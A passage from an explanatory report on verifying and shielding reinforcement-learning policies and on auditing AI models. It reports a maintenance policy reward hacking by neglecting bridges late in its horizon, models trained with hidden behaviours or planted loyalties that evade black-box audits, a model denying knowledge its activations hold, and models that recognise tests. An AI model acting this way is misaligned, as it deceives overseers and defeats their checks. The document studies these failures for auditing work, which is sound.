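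Success rates in simulation would not show whether two policies behave identically. New passengers appear at random, so a policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Gross and colleagues used COOL-MC to build the induced Markov chain of each of the 100 policies and compared the chains. If two policies have the same chain, nobody could tell them apart by watching the taxi in this environment. The policies fell into ten groups, and those within each group had the same chain. The largest group contained 82 policies, all certain to complete five jobs.

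To look for internal differences among the 82, the researchers computed the *saliency* of each input, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that input affects the network's output. They combined the results over all states to rank the ten inputs. The same input ranked first in all the policies they list, but the fuel level ranked second in some and one of the taxi's coordinates ranked second in others. They list 21 policies that shared a ranking with at least one other. If that list is complete, each of the remaining 61 had a unique ranking.

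Gross and colleagues then took five of these policies, each with a different ranking, and required the taxi to complete more than five jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
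| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best choice among their actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A customer who had checked these policies for five jobs would have had no reason to prefer one over another, but with seven jobs, the policy they chose could have been certain to succeed or certain to fail.

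The experiment by Gross and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that internal differences show up as different behaviour when conditions change. They compared only policies with different rankings, and policies with the same ranking might have diverged just as much. They also don't show that the rankings could have predicted which policies would fail.

The divergence arose because the longer task led the taxi into states that the five-job model doesn't contain. Once the model included the extra jobs, COOL-MC found the differences by querying the policies, without needing their weights.

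The researchers recommend combining such policies instead of picking one. With seven jobs, the majority vote always succeeded, while a policy picked at random would have succeeded 42% of the time. With eight jobs, the vote always failed, while a random pick would have succeeded 4.6% of the time. In the last row of the table, the taxi may take any action that at least one of the five policies would choose. This produced an MDP with 6,209 states instead of the full model's 72,064, and it still contained a way to complete all ten jobs with certainty. However, the five policies don't determine which action to take when they disagree, so someone would have to compute this with a model checker.

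### Altering what a policy observes

A checker can look for hidden weaknesses by altering one of a policy's inputs and repeating the verification. One of the seven inputs to the bridge maintenance policy is the current year of the 20-year planning period. In *COOL-MC*, Gross altered this input so that the policy always received a year from 16 to 19, as if the last four-year budget cycle had already begun. The model of how the bridges deteriorate stayed the same, but the probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%.

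The reward probably explains this, because it favours low spending and doesn't count bridges that fail after year 20. The policy can therefore gain reward near the end of the period by spending less on maintenance. Gross calls this reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The network might also have reacted badly to unusual combinations of inputs, but that is less likely because Gross reports that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline.

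A city that used the policy might be left with neglected bridges in year 21. The ordinary check couldn't expose this problem because the model ends in year 20.

Gross only had to query the policy to run this test and a similar one on how detailed the policy's input about the condition of bridge 1 must be. Replacing the bridge's ten-point rating with three broad levels barely changed the failure probability, from 3.547% to 3.542%.

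Gross also calculated the saliency of each input, which requires gradients and therefore access to the network. The condition of bridge 1 influenced the output more than that of either other bridge. In states where only bridge 3 was in poor condition, its condition ranked sixth in saliency among the seven inputs. Gross interprets this as a bias towards bridge 1.

The results for bridge 1 show why a checker shouldn't substitute saliency for verification. The bridge's rating had the strongest influence of the three, yet the policy was just as safe without the exact value. Saliency measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in one input, while the altered-input test measures the effect on the probability of failure, which is what a safety requirement concerns.

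Computing saliency doesn't always require the weights either. A checker that can see the policy's output scores and enter fractional inputs could estimate the gradients from eight queries per state by changing each of the seven inputs slightly. If the checker can see only the chosen action, most small changes would have no visible effect.

The sepsis policy relied on a questionable input even though its survival probability of 87.5% was the highest that any policy could achieve in the model. Gross used two methods to find out which of the 47 patient measurements mattered most to it:

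- **Pruning** removes an input's connections to the network, after which the model checker recomputes the survival probability.
- **Permutation** shuffles one measurement among the patient states, leaves the others unchanged, and records how the policy's choice of treatment changes.

Both methods identified the same measurement, the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. With permutation, it was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

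Gross suspects that the policy continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to how the patient's organs are functioning, and that it might therefore fail for patients outside the model. This does no harm within the model. The network had to distinguish only 716 groups of patients, and past doses may have been an easy way to tell them apart. In a hospital that gave fluids on a different schedule, the same input could lead to the wrong treatment.

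Permutation requires only queries to the network. Pruning edits the weights, but removing an input's connections has the same effect as setting that input to zero, so a checker who can submit any values to the network could get the same result without access to the weights.

### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs to audit it rigorously. A system usually has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and this has proved unreliable for finding backdoors and other unusual failures. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful outputs, for example, they can't tell how the model would behave without it. When they find a failure, they learn little about its cause. The developer can train the model on the failed cases, but this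 may leave the underlying fault in place.

Casper and colleagues also correctly note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The trial-count bound and model checking both depend on such assumptions, so they can provide guarantees when the assumptions hold.

Auditors who have access to the network, rather than only the ability to query it, can alter its internal activations directly and use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also train the network a little further to see whether a harmful ability that seemed absent returns.

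Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's political views. Queries can produce examples in which it does or doesn't. But if no classifier could predict the user's views from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers.

Developers may object that such access would expose their intellectual property. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without the ability to copy the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under legal duties to protect it.

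Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, especially against language models, and that people write some of the most effective black-box attacks. They recommend using both kinds because these tend to find different failures. A search that uses the weights can also miss failures. Amir and colleagues' gradient attack used the weights of the robot policies and missed a third of the collision violations that their verifier found.

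### Experiments on what access adds

Researchers have measured the value of different kinds of access mainly with language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common method, the *auditing game*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an auditor discover it.

*AuditBench* (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it one additional tool at a time. The most successful tools were black-box ones that added a supporting program around the agent's queries. Tools that used the target model's internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models, but the rate stayed at about 34% in another group that had learned their hidden behaviour in a different way. Two methods for interpreting activations, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped little with any type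 of model.

This is evidence that an auditor with more access will not always find more. But it concerns current tools, and an auditor with weight access can still use every black-box tool. A poor white-box tool can, however, waste the auditor's time or point to a wrong answer.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits failed to reveal a model's planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model served, and that detection then improved only modestly.

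Other experiments show that a model can contain information its answers don't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to act as if the user were female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked about their gender, the model refused to answer, but its internal activations during the refusal contained strong signals for "female". An auditor who read only the reply would not have learned what information the model had.

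*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested language models for bias by altering their internal activations. This often indicated substantial bias where a black-box test, which compared only inputs and outputs, had shown little. The researchers then used a different set of altered inputs to confirm that the bias could affect the models' outputs. The right queries could therefore have revealed the bias without internal access, but the original black-box test had not used them. Internal access helped the researchers find the problem.

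To measure what weight access adds, an experiment should give auditors the same flawed models with and without the weights. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) carefully controls access in its main test, where the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can only submit patient data to a medical prediction model and receive its numerical predictions. The researchers planted flaws in some of the models, hid the code that produced them, and recorded every query to check for attempts to look inside. But they provided weights only for two networks without a planted flaw, so the comparison can show whether weights lead to more false alarms, but not whether they help an auditor find real flaws.

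These results may not apply to faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that results can vary greatly with how researchers train the hidden behaviour into a model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Language models also differ from small control policies, for which an exhaustive check is sometimes possible.

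### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Developers can cause this deliberately. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance could change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing its flaws.

A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so this figure doesn't show how many of its test results were misleading.

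Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of ordinary runs, recognises a fraction q of tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. Its failure rate during testing is then (1 − q)p. Excluding a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure. The table gives the chance that a policy with p = 1% will complete 299 trials without failing.

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate during testing | Chance of passing |
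|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 0.79% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 74% |

If the policy recognised a fifth of the tests, the result would be only slightly weaker, but if it recognised nearly all of them, the result would be almost worthless. More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a policy that recognised every test would pass any number of them.

A policy without memory can respond differently in a test only if it receives a different input. Amir and colleagues' robot policies receive only nine numbers, so any clue that they are being tested would have to be in those numbers, for example because simulated sensor readings are less noisy than real ones. A tester could remove the clue by recording readings during normal operation and giving the policy exactly those readings.

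Language models receive much longer inputs, which offer many more possible clues that the model is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task that seems designed to tempt it. A tester can start from a real conversation, but as soon as the model takes an action, the test has to supply a response. A simulated response may differ from what a real user or computer system would have returned.

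## Dependence on the environment model and on a memoryless policy

Model checking gives the same answer for any two policies that act alike, whichever algorithms trained them, but the answer depends on the environment model. The earlier vehicle, which drives either fast or slowly, has a crash probability of about 0.046. Suppose that driving slowly really causes a crash with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.01, and leaves the vehicle where it is with probability 0.48 instead of 0.49. The policy hasn't changed, but the one-step probabilities are now

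- crash: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036
- stay: 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384

The probability of ever crashing rises to 0.036/0.616, or about 5.8%. With a 5% limit, a checker would approve the policy under the first model and reject it under the second.

### How model errors add up

The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For driving slowly, the two models differ by 0.01 for "crash" and 0.01 for "stay", so the distance is 0.01.

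Let P be the induced Markov chain according to the model and Q the chain in the real environment, and suppose that their transition probabilities differ by at most ε in every state. Let xₖ(s) and yₖ(s) be the probabilities of failing within k steps from state s in P and Q. In any state that isn't a failure, the difference between them is

xₖ(s) − yₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′)[xₖ₋₁(s′) − yₖ₋₁(s′)] + Σ [P(s, s′) − Q(s, s′)] yₖ₋₁(s′).

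The first sum is an average of the errors for k − 1 steps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum is at most ε, because y is always between 0 and 1. Each step adds at most ε to the error, so after H steps the failure probability is off by at most Hε.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the error can reach 0.1. A computed failure probability of 2% would then guarantee only that the true probability is at most 12%. The actual error can come close to this bound. For example, a robot that never falls in the model but really falls with probability 0.001 at each step has a 9.5% chance of falling within 100 steps.

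The error is usually smaller when runs are short. The vehicle's trip lasts only about 1.6 steps on average, and its two chains differ by 0.008, so the crash probability can change by at most about 0.013. It actually changed by 0.012. Requirements without a time limit are much more sensitive if runs can continue forever. For example, the robot never falls in the model but is certain to fall eventually in reality.

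Model errors can also reverse a comparison between training algorithms. Suppose one algorithm produces a policy that always drives slowly and another produces one that always drives fast. In the original model, the slow policy crashes with probability 0.020 and the fast policy with probability 0.1. If in reality driving slowly causes a crash with probability 0.06 and leaves the vehicle in place with probability 0.44, the slow policy crashes with probability 0.107 and is more dangerous than the fast one. The bound rules out such a reversal only if the computed probabilities differ by more than 2Hε.

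The bridge maintenance study, *COOL-MC*, takes the deterioration rates for ratings 4 to 7 from earlier work on a bridge's stay cables and constructs the others. Over 20 years, a yearly error of 0.002 could change the result by up to 0.04, more than the policy's failure probability of 0.0355.

### Checking against a set of models

The main response to this problem is to check the policy against every model that might be correct and report the worst result. An interval MDP can represent these models. Its probability ranges here cover uncertainty about the environment, whereas in the earlier method for continuous states they covered differences in the policy's behaviour within a region. A *robust MDP* more generally allows any set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state and action.

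For a fixed policy, the worst-case failure probability is 1 in failure states, and in other states it satisfies

x(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · max Σ μ(s′) x(s′),

where the maximum is over all transition probabilities μ in 𝒫(s, a). It is as if an opponent picked the most harmful permitted probabilities for every action. The checker starts with x = 0 everywhere except in failure states and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

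If the vehicle's probability of crashing when driving slowly is between 0.01 and 0.02, and the probability of "stay" adjusts to keep the total at 1, its overall crash probability is between 0.046 and 0.058. The policy meets a limit of 0.06 in every case. With a limit of 0.05, the checker can't determine whether the policy passes, although it would pass if the true slow-driving crash probability were 0.01. A developer might then have to reject a good policy or collect more data.

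Estimating the model's probabilities can require a lot of data. Estimating a probability of 0.01 to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 observations under the normal approximation, and the model needs such an estimate for every uncertain action in every state. If an action has never been observed in a state, each of its possible outcomes there gets a probability interval from 0 to 1.

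The intervals can be narrower if several transitions share a cause. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position, but each channel's reliability is the same everywhere. Separate intervals would allow a channel to be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. The researchers instead find all channel reliabilities that fit the observations from every position, and use these to narrow the intervals.

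They generated 100,000 runs for each model and computed bounds, which hold with 99.9% confidence, on a policy's probability of meeting its requirement. The table shows these bounds and the time needed to compute them.

| Model | States | Separate intervals | Intervals narrowed by shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, small | 5,463 | 0.67 to 0.814 (4 s) | 0.719 to 0.767 (6 s) |
| Aircraft, large | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.92 (688 s) | 0.754 to 0.85 (883 s) |
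| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 (92 s) | 0.488 to 0.515 (115 s) |

If the required success probability for the small aircraft model were 0.7, the narrower intervals would prove that the policy met it, but the separate intervals would not. For the rover, the separate intervals could not even rule out that the policy always fails. This experiment used optimal policies computed from the true models rather than trained policies, but the same calculation applies to any fixed memoryless policy.

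The narrower bounds rely on the developer knowing which transitions share a cause. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the developer can sometimes detect a mistake about this from the data. If no values for the shared quantities fit all the intervals, the assumed structure is probably wrong, because a correct structure would lead to this result at most 0.1% of the time.

### Transitions missing from the model

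A set of models protects against errors only if it includes the real environment. Schnitzer and colleagues write that existing methods often assume that the developer knows which next states are possible and needs to learn only their probabilities.

The bridge model shows the danger of this assumption. In this model, a bridge that receives no maintenance can lose at most one rating point per year, so a bridge in good condition can't suddenly collapse. Gross's introduction, however, cites the Carola Bridge in Dresden as a reminder that failure can come without warning. The three bridges also deteriorate independently, although they cross the same river and one flood could damage them all. Wider intervals around the existing probabilities would not add sudden collapses or shared flood damage to the model.

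A developer can include a transition that may not exist by giving its probability an interval that starts at 0, but the developer has to think of the transition first. The worst-case equation still works for the probability of reaching a failure state. For more complex requirements about the order of events, whether a transition exists at all can affect the answer. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that verification then becomes more like solving a game and needs a more restricted type of automaton to represent the requirement.

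### The Markov condition and policies with memory

Gross and Spieker claim compatibility with any reinforcement learning algorithm only if the algorithm and its environment together satisfy the Markov property. The environment must therefore be Markovian, and the policy must be memoryless.

If the environment appears to break the condition, the model's states may be missing information. Suppose a vehicle's brakes fail after three consecutive uses. Its position and speed don't determine what happens next, but adding a count of consecutive brake uses to the state solves the problem.

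The same approach works for a policy with a limited memory. If the memory can hold a finite number of values, the checker treats each combination (s, m) of an environment state s and a memory value m as a state of the chain. The transition probabilities are

P((s, m), (s′, m′)) = Σ π(a|s, m) Tr(s, a, s′),

summed over the actions a that would change the memory from m to m′ when the environment moves from s to s′.

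Suppose the vehicle drives slowly on its first step and fast on every later one. One bit of memory is enough to record whether it has taken the first step. Its crash probability is 0.1 after that step and 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.059 at the start. A checker that ignored the memory and assumed the vehicle always repeats its first action would calculate 0.020, about a third of the true risk.

The number of states can be as large as the number of environment states times the number of memory values. Consider a robot on a grid with 100 cells and four possible moves. If it remembers its last three moves, the memory has 4³ = 64 values, which gives 6,400 combinations. If it remembers its last ten, there are about 105 million. COOL-MC earlier took 52 minutes to build a chain with one million states, so a chain for the second case would probably be far too large to build.

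Some requirements also need memory. To check that a robot visits a charging station before it enters a warehouse, the checker must record whether the robot has visited the station. Marzari and colleagues warn that combining a model with an automaton for a complex requirement can make the model exponentially larger.

A recurrent network's hidden state also has finitely many possible values on a computer, but far too many to list. Sixty-four 32-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations. The checker needs only the hidden states that occur, but different histories can lead to different hidden states, and with three possible observations at each step, there are about 3.5 billion histories after 20 steps. If a policy's choices depend on the whole history, the induced chain is infinite, as Heck, Macák and colleagues note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

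Grouping similar hidden states would reduce the number of states, but the checker would then have to prove that the network treats every state in a group similarly. That proof would face the difficulties of analysing recurrent networks. A developer could instead approximate the network with a small finite-memory controller, but the guarantee would cover the deployed system only if that system ran the controller instead of the network.

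Language models that act as agents pose the same problem on a larger scale. The models that Gross and colleagues checked had no memory because each prompt contained only the current state. An agent that browses websites or writes software typically receives a transcript of its earlier actions and their results. A transcript of only 1,000 words and word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions. Also, no MDP gives the probability of everything a website or a user might send back. Limiting the agent's memory between steps to four yes-or-no entries would multiply the number of states by only 16, but the agent might no longer be able to do its job.

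### Continuous states

A developer can make a continuous environment discrete by dividing it into cells, but a careless division can hide failures. Suppose a vehicle moves 0.4 metres closer to a wall at every step, and the model divides the road into cells one metre wide. If the model places the vehicle at the centre of its cell at the start of each step, the vehicle never leaves that cell in the model. The model checker would correctly report that the modelled vehicle never hits the wall, even though the real vehicle would.

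A sound method has to cover every position within a cell, so at each step it must allow for the vehicle either staying in its cell or entering the next one. After ten steps, it must allow for the vehicle being up to ten cells further on, although the vehicle has moved only four metres. This overestimate can cause a false alarm but can't hide a collision. Smaller cells make the result more precise, but their number grows quickly with the number of variables, as it does when a verifier splits a network's inputs.

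Bacci and Parker's interval method is sound, but they assume the environment responds to each action in a known, deterministic way. Their upper bound on the failure probability therefore doesn't account for errors in that model of the environment.

### How a runtime shield works

A *runtime shield* checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. It can be added to a policy trained with any algorithm. Unlike verification, a shield changes what the system does.

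Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from an environment model as follows:

1. For each state s and number of steps k, they compute vₖ(s), the highest probability with which any policy could stay safe for k steps from s. It is 0 if s is already unsafe.
2. For each action a, they compute qₕ(s, a) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) vₕ₋₁(s′). This is the probability of staying safe for h steps if the agent takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards.
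3. The shield allows the action if qₕ(s, a) is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only those that are almost as safe as the best one.

With θ = 0.05, a shield for the original vehicle would block "fast", which has a 10% risk, and allow "slow", which has a risk of about 2%. The crash probability would drop from 0.046 to 0.020.

The shield depends on the model just as verification does. If driving slowly really caused a crash with probability 0.06, the same shield would block the safer action and force the vehicle to take the more dangerous one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world. This saves work and avoids transcription errors, but the model can be no more accurate than the simulator.

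### What a shield guarantees

The original type of shield blocks every action that has a nonzero probability of leading to an unsafe state. If the run starts in a state from which safety is possible, the system never becomes unsafe within the model. But in environments with random events, such a shield may have to block nearly every action.

Shields that accept some risk don't necessarily keep the total risk below the limit. Suppose a robot passes through ten rooms, and each has a safe route and a shortcut with a 4% risk of a crash. With θ = 0.05, the shield allows the shortcut in each room, because the robot could take the safe route in every other room. A policy that takes every shortcut has a 34% chance of crashing.

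Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total failure probability and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, each with a button that always causes a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that presses the button in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that presses both buttons always crashes. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. To enforce the limit, it must therefore block at least one of the buttons for every policy, including the safe policy that presses only that button.

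*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent divide its risk in advance. The run starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted failure probability. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the shield checks that the average of these budgets doesn't exceed the current one. In the coin example, the agent could assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B before the toss. A finished policy that outputs only actions doesn't provide these budgets, so someone would have to calculate them.

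Their shield also works with a robust MDP learned from data, which contains a set of possible transition probabilities. The shield uses the average budget under the worst probabilities in that set, so the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the learned model. Their experiments show that shields based on a single estimate of each probability can violate the safety requirement. The robust version still needs data collected beforehand from the environment or a simulator.

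### An experiment with a learned environment model

Brorholt and colleagues tested shields that learn the transition probabilities while the agent trains. They specified the possible transitions in advance and recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes from the data collected so far. They trained agents with Q-learning in five small environments, with 100 runs for each configuration, and used the model checker PRISM to compute each final policy's probability of an unsafe episode.

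In an environment called Gravity, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must avoid being dragged in. The researchers compared three conditions, with θ = 0.05 and a look-ahead of 100 steps:

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| Computed from the true model | 4.5% | 19.9 |
| Computed from the learned model | About 4% | 8.3 |

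The agent with the learned shield was about as safe as the agent with the shield based on the true model, but it earned less than half the reward. The learned shield uses worst-case estimates for transitions with little data, so it blocks some safe actions.

A shield can also fail because its look-ahead is too short. In the Crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, while no episodes were unsafe with a look-ahead of 100 steps or more.

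In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the threshold θ was 5%. The shield mostly used its fallback rule because no action met the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found an imperfect route, which seemed safer than the alternatives because the shield had more data about it. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed.

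### Shielding a finished policy

A shield can make a finished policy safer but less useful. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot arm that kept reaching for an onion while its shield kept steering the gripper away from nearby bottles. The repeated corrections reduced the danger but eventually blocked progress on the task. The paper proposes using the corrections to retrain the policy. The retrained policy would need to be verified again.

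A checker can verify the policy and shield together by treating them as a single policy. If the shield tracks a risk budget or the history of the run, that information becomes part of that policy's memory and increases the number of states.

A shield gives little protection against errors in the environment model if the verification uses the same model. If that model leaves out ice, the verifier may approve a policy that makes the vehicle skid, and the shield won't intervene. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems whose planner and world model share an error. It describes an alternative called *runtime assurance*, which monitors the system and hands control to a trusted backup when conditions leave a specified range. This helps with ice only if the monitor can detect that the road is slippery and the backup can still stop the vehicle.
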